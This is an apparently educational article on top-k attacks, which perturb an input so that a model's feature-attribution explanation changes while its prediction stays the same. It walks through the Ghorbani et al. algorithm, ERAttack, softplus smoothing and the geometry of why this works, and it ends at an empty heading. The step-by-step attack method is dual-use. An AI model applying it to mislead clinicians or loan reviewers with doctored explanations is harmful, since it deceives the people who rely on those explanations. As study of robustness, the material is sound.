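# Top-k attacks on explanations of machine-learning predictions

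## What does a top-k attack change?

A top-k attack makes a small, deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that alters the explanation of the model's prediction but not the prediction itself. People who act on predictions often want a reason for them, and explanation software usually provides one by ranking the input features that counted most towards the prediction. The attack pushes features at the top of this ranking out of the first k places. The attacker does not alter the model or the explanation software.

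### Scores, labels and attributions

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed set of classes. It computes a number for every class, the class score, and its label is the class with the highest score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, write this as

$$\text{label}(x) = \operatorname{argmax}_{c} S_c(x)$$

where $S_c(x)$ is the score of class $c$ for the input $x$. Many networks then turn the scores into probabilities. The two are not interchangeable for someone who wants an explanation: as Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman noted in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013), the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of the other classes fall.

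An explainer takes one prediction and scores how much each input feature (a pixel, a word, an applicant's income) contributed to it. The list of scores is called an attribution. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines it as a vector $(a_1, \ldots, a_n)$ in which $a_i$ is the contribution of feature $x_i$ to the output. The definition also needs a baseline, an input that represents the absence of any signal, such as an all-black image, because measuring a feature's effect requires a comparison with a case where the feature is missing. For images, the scores can be drawn as a picture, and the attribution is then called a saliency map.

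"Contribution" has no single agreed meaning, and the common explainers differ mainly in what they put in its place.

The plain gradient measures how sensitive a class score is to each pixel. Simonyan and colleagues set out to rank an image's pixels by their influence on that score. In a linear model, the size of each pixel's weight gives the ranking directly. A deep network is not linear, but near any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score with respect to each pixel.

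Integrated gradients repairs a defect of the plain gradient, which can be zero for a feature that plainly mattered. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat afterwards: at $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, although $x$ did all the work. Their method adds up the gradients along the whole straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input, which makes the scores sum exactly to the difference in output between the two ends:

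$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha (x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

SmoothGrad reduces noise in gradient maps. Smilkov and colleagues found that the derivative at a single pixel changes sharply between images that look identical to people, so they add random noise to many copies of the input, compute a gradient map for each copy and average the maps. Using more than about 50 copies hardly changed the averaged map.

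LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), computes an attribution without using gradients. It removes random parts of the input (words from a text, patches from an image), records the model's output for each altered copy, and fits a small linear model to those outputs, with more weight on the copies closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the attribution.

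SHAP scores features using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. If an input's features are revealed one at a time, each changes the model's expected output by an amount that depends on the order. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) average each feature's change over all orders. They estimate this average with a weighted regression on model outputs, a method they call kernel SHAP. LIME and kernel SHAP are query-only explainers, meaning they need only the model's outputs.

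The choice of explainer alone can determine which feature ranks first. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients assigns all the credit to $x_1$, which determines the minimum, while the Shapley rule assigns half to each variable. They concede that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective. A feature is therefore always "most important" according to some explainer, and an attacker has to choose which explainer's list to change.

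### Why readers see only the top of the list

An attribution for a photograph has a score for every pixel, which is far more scores than anyone can read. Ribeiro and colleagues argued that users can't reasonably be expected to understand a prediction based on hundreds or thousands of features, even if they can inspect every weight, and that lay people may prefer a small number of weighted features. They therefore built a limit into LIME. The user chooses a number K, and the method selects K features and then fits weights to only those. In their image examples, K was 10 patches.

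Other tools shorten the list only when they display it. The standard waterfall plot in SHAP's software sorts the features by the size of their scores, shows ten by default and groups the smaller ones together at the bottom. The list is even shorter in consumer credit. The CFPB, the US regulator for consumer finance, sets no number of reasons that a lender must give for refusing an application, but its official interpretation of the rule is that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. If a lender chooses to take its reasons from an explainer and follows that guidance, the applicant will not see the feature ranked fifth.

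When an explanation shows only the top k features, the boundary between ranks k and k+1 matters much more than any other. In a list of ten, a feature that drops from tenth to eleventh disappears, while a drop from 40th to 60th changes nothing the reader can see.

### The attacker's problem

The top-k set is the set of the k items with the highest scores in an attribution. If $T_k(x)$ is that set for the clean input, the input before the attacker touches it, and $\delta$ is the change the attacker adds, then the top-k overlap is the share of the original set that survives:

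$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|T_k(x) \cap T_k(x + \delta)|}{k}$$

Top-k overlap is also called top-k intersection or precision@k. An overlap of 1 means that the same k features are still on the list, in any order, and an overlap of 0 means that none of them are. The right k depends on the data. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) used the top 1,000 pixels for photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and the top 100 for the much smaller pictures in CIFAR-10. For a loan application with six fields, a k of 3 is enough.

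Ghorbani and colleagues state the attacker's problem as a search for the change that does the most damage to the attribution under two conditions:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(I(x),\, I(x+\delta)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad \text{label}(x+\delta) = \text{label}(x)$$

Here $I$ is the attribution and $D$ measures how much it has changed, for instance by counting the pixels that have dropped out of the top k. The search takes small steps that follow the model's derivatives.

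The number $\epsilon$ is the perturbation budget, the largest input change the attacker may make. Ghorbani and colleagues measure it per feature (the L-infinity norm), so a budget of 8 lets every pixel value move at once, but none by more than 8 on the usual 0 to 255 scale. *Training for Stable Explanation for Free* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, NeurIPS 2024) instead limits the total length of the change (the L2 norm), which lets an attacker use the whole budget on one feature. In an input with 10,000 features, moving every feature by 0.01 uses an L-infinity budget of 0.01 but an L2 budget of 1, so one cannot compare attack results across papers by $\epsilon$ alone. Both norms also ignore units, so anyone applying them to a loan file must first decide how many dollars of savings count as much as one year of age.

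The attack has to leave the predicted label unchanged, but it can still change the model's output. If a model approves every applicant whose estimated chance of repayment exceeds one half, an attack that lowers the estimate from 0.95 to 0.55 meets this condition, although a bank officer who sees the estimate would notice. In their survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, Baniecki and Biecek (2023) give a stricter condition, under which the model's output has to stay approximately the same. The original experiments come close to meeting that condition too. Ghorbani and colleagues report that their attacks on ImageNet photographs changed no labels and did not significantly change the model's confidence.

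### Attacks that resemble it

Most work on deceptive inputs concerns ordinary adversarial examples, inputs changed slightly so that a classifier assigns the wrong label. Baniecki and Biecek compare these with attacks on explanations. For an input $x$, an altered input $x'$, a model $f$ and an explainer $g$, an ordinary adversarial example achieves $f(x) \neq f(x')$. An attack on the explanation changes the explanation, $g(f, x) \neq g(f, x')$, while keeping the prediction nearly the same, $f(x) \approx f(x')$.

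Someone who knows the right answer can catch a wrong label, but a top-k attack is harder to detect because the label may well be right. Ghorbani and colleagues describe a pathology image that a model correctly classifies as malignant. A clinician might use the saliency map to decide where to take a biopsy. The map for an almost identical image, also classified as malignant, could lead the clinician to a different part of the tissue, and checking only the diagnosis would not reveal the problem.

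A top-k attack leaves the model's weights fixed. An attacker with more access can also change the model, by fine-tuning its weights or poisoning its training data until the explanations are the ones they want. Baniecki and Biecek class these as separate attacks.

*Geometry-Inspired Top-k Adversarial Perturbations* (Tursynbek, Petiushko and Oseledets, 2020) describes a different kind of top-k attack, which targets predictions instead of explanations. Search engines and image-recognition services often return the k most likely classes, and an ordinary adversarial example tends to leave the true class among them, often in second place. The attack in this paper changes the input to push the true class out of the top k. It ranks classes by the model's output, so the predicted label has to change for the attack to succeed. The attack on explanations ranks features by their attribution scores, and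 it fails if the label changes.

### A loan application with six features

The perturbation budget limits how far the input moves. The change in the explanation has to be measured separately, and the obvious measure, the distance between the old and new lists of scores, can give the wrong answer. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a six-feature loan model. The table adapts their numbers. A and B are attributions that might result from two different small changes to the same application.

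| Feature | Original | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Income | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Education | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Spouse | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Race | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Age | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| L2 distance from original | – | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Top-3 overlap | – | 2/3 | 3/3 |

The applicant's original top three features are savings, income and education. Version A changes two scores, income by 0.5 and spouse by 0.3, so its distance from the original is $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.09} \approx 0.58$. Version B changes four scores, and its distance is $\sqrt{0.25 + 0.01 + 0.09 + 0.01} = 0.60$. A is closer to the original by this measure, but spouse replaces income in its top three. B keeps the same top three features and only moves income ahead of savings.

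Margins, the differences in score between features inside the top-k set and features outside it, explain the result. Income originally scored 0.4 above spouse, but in version A it scores 0.4 below. In version B the scores fall mostly together, and the narrowest margin between the top three and the rest grows from 0.3 to 0.5. A distance adds up all changes in the scores, whether or not they move a feature into or out of the top-k set.

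B is farther from the original than A partly because its scores are smaller overall. Ghorbani and colleagues divide each attribution by its total before comparing, so that only relative scores count. Doing the same here puts B nearer to the original than A (0.15 against 0.18). But even when the totals are equal, a larger distance doesn't always mean a greater change in the top features. Moving 0.2 from education to spouse in the original scores gives a distance of 0.28 and drops education from the top three. Moving 0.4 from savings to income instead gives a distance of 0.57 but keeps all three features on the list. In Chen and colleagues' companion example, a saliency map for an image, the map nearer to the original kept 36% of the top 50 pixels and the more distant one kept 92%.

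A distance between score vectors does not measure how much the top-k list that a reader sees has changed. An attack that only maximises this distance may use up the allowed perturbation on score changes that leave the list the same. Even if a defender keeps the distance small, an important feature may still drop off the list.

### Where the idea came from

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou posted their paper in 2017 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2019. Baniecki and Biecek say that, to the best of their knowledge, it introduced the first adversarial attack on explanations. Smilkov and colleagues had already plotted the instability of explanations in 2017, on images that the model kept classifying correctly, but had treated it as noise to average away. Ghorbani and colleagues asked how somebody could exploit it deliberately. Of their attacks on feature scores, the top-k attack directly targeted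 the highest-ranked features, while the others shifted a saliency map's centre of mass or moved its scores into a region chosen by the attacker.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explainers, lists the finding among the field's established results and cites the 2017 paper. It states the finding in a stronger form than a top-k attack requires, in which the change in the attribution can be arbitrarily large. No change can be arbitrarily large when the attribution has a fixed total, as in Ghorbani and colleagues' experiments, and the attacker does not need one that large. If two features' scores lie close together on either side of the top-k cutoff, a very small change is enough to swap their order.

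## How is the attack computed?

To swap two features with similar scores, an attacker has to find the right change to the input. Random changes are a poor way to search among 100,000 pixel values, so the attacker usually differentiates the explanation. This means computing how slightly brightening each pixel would change the scores, then adjusting all the pixels in the direction that helps swap the features. The attacker needs access to the model's weights to do this, so attacks on explainers that only query the model need other methods.

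### A goal with a useful derivative

The attacker wants to minimise top-k overlap, but overlap is a count. It stays constant while the scores drift and jumps when a feature crosses the cutoff, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction to move in. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore minimise a different quantity, the summed score of the features that were on the list to begin with:

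$$\min_{\delta}\; \sum_{i \in B} I_i(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad \text{label}(x+\delta) = \text{label}(x)$$

Here $B$ is the top-k set of the clean input. The sum changes gradually with the input, and if it falls far enough, features start to drop out of the top k.

The set $B$ has to stay fixed for this to work. In *Manifold Integrated Gradients*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2024) give a formula for the same attack with the two inputs swapped. It takes the top k features of the altered input and adds up their scores on the clean one. A low value would mean that the new list consists of formerly unimportant features, which is close to what the attacker wants. But like the overlap, this quantity changes only when a feature enters or leaves the list, so it has no useful derivative. Their description in words matches Ghorbani and colleagues'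 version, so the swap is probably a slip.

The two conditions, a small input change and an unchanged label, have hardly changed since 2017, and *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) still requires both.

### The algorithm

Ghorbani and colleagues' search runs as follows.

1. Compute the attribution of the clean input, take absolute values and divide them by their total, so that the scores add up to one.
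2. Record the k features with the highest scores. This is the set $B$.
3. Compute the derivative of the summed score of $B$ with respect to every input feature, and move each feature by a fixed step $\alpha$ in the direction that lowers the sum.
4. If a feature is now further than $\epsilon$ from its clean value, move it back to the limit.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for $P$ rounds. Of all the inputs visited, discard those with a different label and return the one with the lowest sum.

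In symbols, with $D$ for the negative of the summed score, step 3 is

$$x^{p} = x^{p-1} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x D(x^{p-1})\big)$$

Without the division in step 1, the attack could lower the sum by shrinking all the scores together, which would leave the ranking unchanged.

Taking only the sign of the derivative suits a per-feature budget, because moving a feature with a small derivative less doesn't allow the others to move further. Under an L2 budget, which all features share, it is more effective to move the features with large derivatives further.

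Ghorbani and colleagues used 300 rounds with a step of 0.5. With a budget of 8, a pixel that keeps moving in one direction reaches its limit after 16 rounds. In the remaining rounds, individual pixels can still change direction as the derivatives change.

The label does not affect the choice of steps, so the search can cross the decision boundary and come back. Only the final selection enforces the condition on the label.

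Each round takes more computation than a step of an ordinary adversarial attack. A gradient explanation is already a derivative of the model, so differentiating it requires second derivatives. For an input with 100,000 features, the full matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian, would have ten billion entries. The attacker doesn't need to build this matrix, because the derivative of a sum of gradient scores is the Hessian multiplied by a single vector, a product that software can compute directly. According to Chen and colleagues, differentiating the difference between two features' scores takes at least two backward passes through the network.

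Explainers that average many gradients multiply the computation the attack needs, which slows it but doesn't prevent it. Ghorbani and colleagues approximated integrated gradients with 100 points along the path, so 300 rounds meant differentiating 30,000 gradients for each image. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) uses 200 points, which would double the number of gradients.

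Carbone, Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2021), in *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise Explanations under Adversarial Attacks*, ran the same top-k attack for 10 rounds and treated the outcome as a proxy for the worst case near the input. A search that short may stop well before it finds the worst change, so surviving it is weaker evidence that an explanation is stable than surviving 300 rounds.

### One step by hand

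A model with three inputs is small enough to attack on paper. Suppose that a lender approves an application when the score

$$S = x_1 + 0.9\,x_2 + 0.2\,x_3 + 4\,x_3\,(x_2 - x_1)$$

exceeds 1.5. The applicant's values are (1, 1, 0), so S is 1.9 and the lender approves. The explainer is the plain gradient, and the explanation shows only the top feature (k = 1). The gradient scores are

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_1} = 1 - 4x_3, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_2} = 0.9 + 4x_3, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_3} = 0.2 + 4(x_2 - x_1)$$

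At the clean input they are 1, 0.9 and 0.2. The first feature leads, and $B$ contains only $x_1$.

The three scores add up to $2.1 + 4(x_2 - x_1)$, so the normalised score of the first feature is

$$I_1 = \frac{1 - 4x_3}{2.1 + 4(x_2 - x_1)}$$

The attacker wants this fraction to fall. Raising $x_3$ lowers the numerator. Raising $x_2$ or lowering $x_1$ increases the denominator. The signed step therefore lowers $x_1$ and raises the other two, and with a step of 0.05 the result is:

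| | Clean input | After one step |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 1, 0) | (0.95, 1.05, 0.05) |
| Gradient scores | (1, 0.9, 0.2) | (0.8, 1.1, 0.6) |
| Normalised scores | (0.476, 0.429, 0.095) | (0.32, 0.44, 0.24) |
| Top feature | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
| S | 1.9 | 1.925 |

The explanation now names a different feature as the most important one. The applicant is still approved, with a score that has barely moved.

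Even this step was larger than necessary. After a step of size $s$ in the same direction, the first two scores are $1 - 4s$ and $0.9 + 4s$, which are equal at $s = 0.0125$. S is then 1.9025. Any larger step puts $x_2$ ahead of $x_1$.

If the budget is also 0.05, a second round leaves the input unchanged. The derivatives keep their signs, so the step moves the input to (0.9, 1.1, 0.1), and the clipping in step 4 returns it to (0.95, 1.05, 0.05).

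### Why ReLU networks need a substitute

The lender's formula is smooth, but many neural networks are not, because they are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 as its input crosses zero. Between these jumps, the network's gradient is constant, so the derivative of that gradient is zero. A gradient explanation can change abruptly at a jump, but its derivative does not indicate where the nearest jump is, so step 3 of the algorithm would have no nonzero derivative to follow.

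For explainers that multiply the gradient by the input, the derivative doesn't vanish completely. Chen and colleagues derive two parts, one from the multiplication and one from the Hessian. In a ReLU network only the first part remains, and it does not show how the gradient would change.

Ghorbani and colleagues get around this by replacing each ReLU with softplus, a smooth approximation, while they compute the derivatives. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, do the same and write the function as

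$$\text{softplus}_\beta(z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(1 + e^{\beta z}\right)$$

Softplus gets closer to ReLU as $\beta$ increases. Its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1 around zero instead of jumping. This gives it a nonzero second derivative, which the attacker can use to find input changes that alter the explanation.

When a unit's input is −0.1, its ReLU is off, and the slope stays at 0 if the input changes slightly. Softplus with $\beta = 10$ has a slope of about 0.27 at the same point, and the derivative of that slope with respect to the input is about 2. The attacker can tell from this positive derivative that raising the input would switch the unit on. Raising it to 0.1 increases the softplus slope to about 0.73 and the real ReLU's slope from 0 to 1.

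An attack computed on the smooth copy can work on the original network because the two have nearly the same outputs, and their gradients differ mainly through units close to the kink at zero. When the search pushes such a unit across zero, the original network's gradient changes too, and more abruptly. A very large $\beta$ confines the signal to units almost exactly at zero, but a small $\beta$ makes the copy a poor approximation of the original.

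Ghorbani and colleagues report that their altered images also worked against the original ReLU network. Dombrowski and colleagues likewise switched back to ReLU before testing, and the explanations still closely resembled their targets. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), whose attack changes the model's weights instead of the input, lists GELU and SiLU as possible alternatives to softplus and also restores ReLU before measuring success.

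Some experiments skip that last step. In *Defense Against Explanation Manipulation*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2021) trained their networks with softplus from the start and ran both the explanations and the attacks on those networks. Their results therefore apply to softplus networks and do not show how well the same attack would work on ReLU networks.

### Keeping the prediction in place

Checking the label at the end is the simplest way to meet the second condition, but it lets the model's confidence change. Other attacks restrict the output more tightly.

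Tang and colleagues require the predicted class's score to stay within a set tolerance of its original value. This rules out some changes that preserve the predicted label, but it does not necessarily protect the ranking. In the lender's model, a tolerance of 0.01 on S excludes the step of 0.05, which raised S by 0.025. A step of 0.02 changes S by only about 0.005 but is enough to put $x_2$ first.

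Dombrowski and colleagues add a penalty to the quantity they minimise. The penalty grows with the squared difference between the old and new outputs, and a constant $\gamma$ sets its weight. In their experiments, no classification changed, and the median difference between the output vectors was of the order of 0.001.

A fixed $\gamma$, however, has to be guessed. If it is too small, the attack changes the prediction, and if it is too large, the attack fails to change the explanation. Chen and colleagues instead adjust the weights during the attack, giving more weight to conditions that the current input violates more. They measure the violation by how far the new prediction is from the old one, using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Some of their models compare two inputs, and attacking these requires keeping three predictions steady.

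### Moving the map instead of the list

The same loop can pursue other goals if the attacker changes only the quantity in step 3. For images, Ghorbani and colleagues define a mass-centre attack, which treats the normalised scores as weights, computes the average position of the weighted pixels and pushes it as far as possible from where it started. Their targeted attack raises the summed score of a region that the attacker picks. In one example, the model classified a photograph correctly as a trailer truck, and the attack shifted the focus of the saliency map to a cloud above the truck. Dombrowski and colleagues go further and specify the score of every pixel. They minimise

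$$\|h(x_{adv}) - h^t\|^2 + \gamma\,\|g(x_{adv}) - g(x)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the explanation, $h^t$ is the map the attacker wants and $g$ is the network's output. After a few thousand rounds, the explanation of a dog photograph looked like that of a cat photograph. For another image they chose a target map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". This expression has no term for the size of the input change, and the procedure as they describe it only keeps pixel values in the valid range, so they measured afterwards how similar the images were. *eXIAA* (2025) constructs the change differently, by finding the k pixels with the highest scores in a second image and injecting them into the first.

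### Adding up the margins

Chen and colleagues define a top-k attack in terms of margins. Number the features by their rank on the clean input, and let $h(x, i, j) = I_i(x) - I_j(x)$ be the margin between features $i$ and $j$. Their attack, ERAttack (short for explanation ranking attack), minimises the sum of all margins between a feature inside the top-k set and one outside it:

$$\min_{x'} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \sum_{j=k+1}^{n} h(x', i, j)$$

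For the six-feature loan application with k = 3, this is a sum of nine margins. The lender's model has two margins, 0.1 between the first and second features and 0.8 between the first and third. The step of 0.05 changes them to −0.3 and 0.2. A negative margin means that the outside feature now ranks above the inside one.

ERAttack looks more thorough than lowering the summed score of the top features, because it also rewards raising the features below them. When the scores are normalised, though, the two goals are the same. Let $T$ be the summed score of the original top k. If all the scores add up to one, the features outside share $1 - T$. Each inside score appears $n-k$ times in the double sum and each outside score appears $k$ times with a minus sign, so the sum is

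$$(n-k)\,T - k\,(1 - T) = nT - k$$

This falls exactly when $T$ falls. Chen and colleagues normalise the scores in their experiments on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, so ERAttack has the same goal there as the 2017 attack. On tabular data they use raw absolute gradients, so the two goals differ. Halving every score in the loan example would reduce the sum of the margins from 6.0 to 3.0 without changing the list.

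The paper compares ERAttack with an attack that maximises the squared distance between the old and new attributions. This distance can increase even when the top feature's lead grows. In the lender's model, with a budget of 0.05 per feature, the largest possible squared distance is 0.24. Two inputs reach it. The first, (0.95, 1.05, 0.05), has scores of 0.8, 1.1 and 0.6. The second, (0.95, 1.05, −0.05), has scores of 1.2, 0.7 and 0.6, so $x_1$ leads by more than before. The lender approves both applications. The squared distance gives an attacker no reason to prefer the first input, while ERAttack's sum is −0.1 for the first and 1.1 for the second.

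Another drawback of squared distance is that its derivative is zero at the clean input, where the distance is at its minimum of zero, so the attacker has to start from a slightly shifted input. On most of Chen and colleagues' datasets and models, ERAttack displaced more of the top features than the squared-distance attack did.

### When the sum falls and the list stays

Lowering the sum of the top features' scores does not always change which features are on the list. In the loan application, the top three features (savings, income and education) originally account for 2.7 of the total score of 3.4, or 79%. Suppose one input change moves 0.4 from savings to race and age, in equal parts. The top three's share falls to 68%, but the list stays the same because education, the lowest of them, still has 0.7 and no other feature has more than 0.4. Suppose another change instead moves 0.2 from education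 to spouse. The share falls only to 74%, but spouse replaces education in the top three. An attack that minimises the sum would choose the first change, and so would ERAttack.

The problem comes from summing the scores. The attack can lower the sum most by reducing whichever top feature's score is easiest to reduce, even if that feature is far above the cutoff, but the list changes only when the lowest-scoring feature inside it falls below the highest-scoring one outside. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that, with their objective, the search can reach a point where no small step lowers the sum further, even though no pair has flipped.

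For their theoretical analysis, they therefore treat every margin as a separate target. In each round, this version of the attack uses a linear approximation to look for a step within a small radius that should reduce all the margins together while keeping the output nearly constant. If the actual reduction falls too far short of the predicted one, the attack rejects the step and shrinks the radius. It drops margins that it can't reduce any further. The attack succeeds when one pair flips and fails if no margins remain. The number of margins is $k(n-k)$, which is 160 for a table with 28 features and k = 8, but more than 325,000 for their brain-network data with 6,555 features and k = 50. They use the summed version in the experiments that measure how many features leave the list.

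An attacker who uses a sum can partly avoid the problem with little extra computation. The search already computes the attribution at every input it visits, so it can also count the overlap there and return the input with the lowest overlap instead of the lowest sum. This doesn't help if the search never visits inputs with low overlap. The number of features that any of these attacks displaces is therefore only a lower bound on what an attacker can achieve, since a better search within the same budget might displace more.

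## Why can the ranking move while the prediction stays?

A label depends on the values of a model's class scores at the input, while a gradient attribution depends on the slope of one of those scores. A score's slope can change while its value stays the same, just as the uphill direction changes for someone walking around a hill at constant height. A top-k attack searches for an input change that keeps the output almost constant but turns the gradient enough to reorder the features.

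### Value and slope

If an attacker adds a small change $\delta$ to the input, the score changes by approximately $\nabla S(x) \cdot \delta$. Ghorbani and colleagues use the corresponding approximation for the gradient:

$$\nabla S(x+\delta) - \nabla S(x) \approx H\delta$$

$H$ is the Hessian. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which feature $i$'s gradient score changes as feature $j$ moves.

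To a first approximation, the attacker needs $\nabla S(x) \cdot \delta = 0$ to keep the score unchanged. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each has 150,528 inputs, so this single equation leaves 150,527 independent directions. Keeping all 1,000 ImageNet class scores unchanged removes at most 1,000 directions.

For the lender's three-feature model, the Hessian is the same at every input:

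$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & -4 \\ 0 & 0 & 4 \\ -4 & 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The attack step worked out by hand earlier was $\delta = (-0.05, 0.05, 0.05)$. It changed the gradient scores by $H\delta = (-0.2, 0.2, 0.4)$, from (1, 0.9, 0.2) to (0.8, 1.1, 0.6). The step's effects on the prediction score mostly cancel. The slope contributes −0.05 + 0.045 + 0.01 = 0.005, and the curvature adds 0.02.

A linear model $S = w \cdot x$ is immune only when the explanation is the plain gradient. Its gradient is $w$ at every input and its Hessian is zero, so no input change can reorder the features. Ghorbani and colleagues say that an attack on the explanation requires some non-linearity. Integrated gradients, however, gives feature $i$ of a linear model the score $w_i(x_i - x_i')$, where $x_i'$ is the baseline, and this score depends on the input. For example, if two features have equal weights, baselines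 of zero and values of 1.00 and 0.99, lowering the first value by 0.02 swaps their ranks.

### Does fragility grow with the number of inputs?

Ghorbani and colleagues argue that explanations become more fragile as the number of inputs grows. Their derivation uses a set of weights followed by one non-linear function, $S = g(w \cdot x)$, of which logistic regression is an example. The gradient is $w\,g'(w \cdot x)$ and the Hessian is $w w^\top g''(w \cdot x)$. Dividing the change in feature $i$'s score by the score itself gives

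$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla S)_i} = \frac{w_i\,(w \cdot \delta)\,g''(w \cdot x)}{w_i\,g'(w \cdot x)} = (w \cdot \delta)\,\frac{g''(w \cdot x)}{g'(w \cdot x)}$$

Under a per-feature budget $\epsilon$, the attacker maximizes $w \cdot \delta$ by moving every feature by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. Then $w \cdot \delta = \epsilon \|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Ghorbani and colleagues assume that training keeps the L2 length of $w$ roughly fixed. If that length is 1 and all $d$ weights have the same size, each absolute weight is $1/\sqrt{d}$ and their sum is $\sqrt{d}$, which is about 55 for the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image and 388 for the larger photograph. If a single feature has all the weight, the sum is 1 regardless of the number of inputs.

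The growth depends on the per-feature budget, which allows a larger total change as $d$ increases. With an L2 budget of $\epsilon$, $w \cdot \delta$ is at most $\epsilon$ times the length of $w$, and the relative change doesn't grow with $d$.

The right-hand side of the formula is the same for every feature, so all the feature scores grow or shrink by the same proportion. The ranking and top-k set of a logistic regression therefore stay the same, no matter how many inputs the model has. An attacker also can't change the model's gradient while keeping its output fixed, because both depend on $\delta$ only through $w \cdot \delta$.

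Reordering features takes at least two hidden units whose weights are not proportional. In an appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues analyse such a two-layer network, $S = \sum_j v_j\,g(w_j \cdot x)$, whose gradient is

$$\nabla S = \sum_j v_j\,g'(w_j \cdot x)\,w_j$$

This is a mixture of the units' weight vectors, in proportions that depend on the input. If a change to the input increases one unit's share, the features with large weights in that unit move up the ranking.

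They also report that explanations of CIFAR-10 images withstood their attacks better than explanations of the larger ImageNet photographs, which agrees with the dimension argument. But the two experiments used different networks and values of k, so they do not isolate the effect of input size.

### The angle between the two weak directions

In the two-layer network, the explanation and the score change fastest in different directions. Ghorbani and colleagues assume that the units' weight vectors are at right angles to each other. The gradient then changes fastest when the input moves along the weights of one unit, while the score changes fastest when it moves along a mixture of all the units' weights. If 100 units contribute equally, the angle between the two directions is about 84 degrees.

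They tested this on a real network by computing both directions for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and measuring the angle between them. For this experiment they replaced the ReLU units with softplus and retrained the network, which kept its accuracy of 73%. They show the angles in a histogram but give no average, and conclude that the fragility of the explanation can be orthogonal to the fragility of the prediction.

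With 3,072 inputs, two directions chosen at random also usually lie within about 2 degrees of a right angle, so the measured angle isn't evidence of a special defect in the network. An attacker doesn't need such a defect, because any small step at right angles to the gradient leaves the score nearly constant. If the explanation's weakest direction is nearly at right angles to the gradient, the attacker can step almost entirely along it.

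### Walking along a curved surface

Dombrowski and colleagues use the contour-line picture to derive a bound. They consider the surface of all inputs for which the predicted class has the same output $c$. The gradient is perpendicular to this surface at every point. An attack that keeps the output constant moves the input along the surface, and the explanation changes because the gradient changes direction.

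They divide the gradient by its length, since rescaling all the scores does not alter their relative importance, and write $h$ for the result. The principal curvatures of the surface measure how fast this unit vector turns as one moves along the surface in different directions. On a circle of radius $r$, for example, the curvature is $1/r$. For a softplus network whose gradient stays longer than some fixed positive value near the input, they prove that

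$$\|h(p) - h(p_0)\| \le |\lambda_{max}|\; d_g(p, p_0) \le \beta C\, d_g(p, p_0)$$

Here $p$ and $p_0$ are two inputs on the surface, $\lambda_{max}$ is the largest principal curvature nearby, and $C$ depends on the network's weights. The geodesic distance $d_g$ is the length of the shortest path from $p$ to $p_0$ along the surface. On a strongly curved surface, this path can be much longer than the straight line between them, so two nearly identical images can have very different explanations.

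As the softplus parameter $\beta$ grows towards the ReLU limit, the bound goes to infinity. The constant-output surface of a ReLU network is made of flat pieces and bends only at the kinks where they meet. Ghorbani and colleagues sketch a two-feature example in which crossing from one flat piece to the next turns the gradient from horizontal to vertical. The first-order formula does not capture these kinks, so for ReLU networks it mainly describes the smooth copy of the network that attackers differentiate.

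The top feature can change even when the surface bends only slightly. In the lender's model, the inputs (1, 1, 0) and (0.9957, 1, 0.02) have the same score, 1.9. The gradient is (1, 0.9, 0.2) at the first input and about (0.92, 0.98, 0.22) at the second. It turns by less than 5 degrees, but $x_2$ replaces $x_1$ as the top feature because their gradient components were already close. The geometric bound limits how far the whole explanation can move, but does not account for how close the features' importance scores are.

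Training data may also leave part of the slope undetermined. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020), which studies attacks that change the model, considers data that lie on a thin surface within the space of possible inputs. It uses a theorem that a function on such a surface can be extended to the whole space with any choice of derivatives perpendicular to the surface. Suppose two features are equal in every real example. The functions $x_1 + x_2$ and $5x_1 - 3x_2$ then make identical predictions on all real data, so accuracy on that data can't show which slopes a model has. But the gradient ranks the features equally in the first function and puts $x_1$ ahead in the second.

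### Margin divided by curvature

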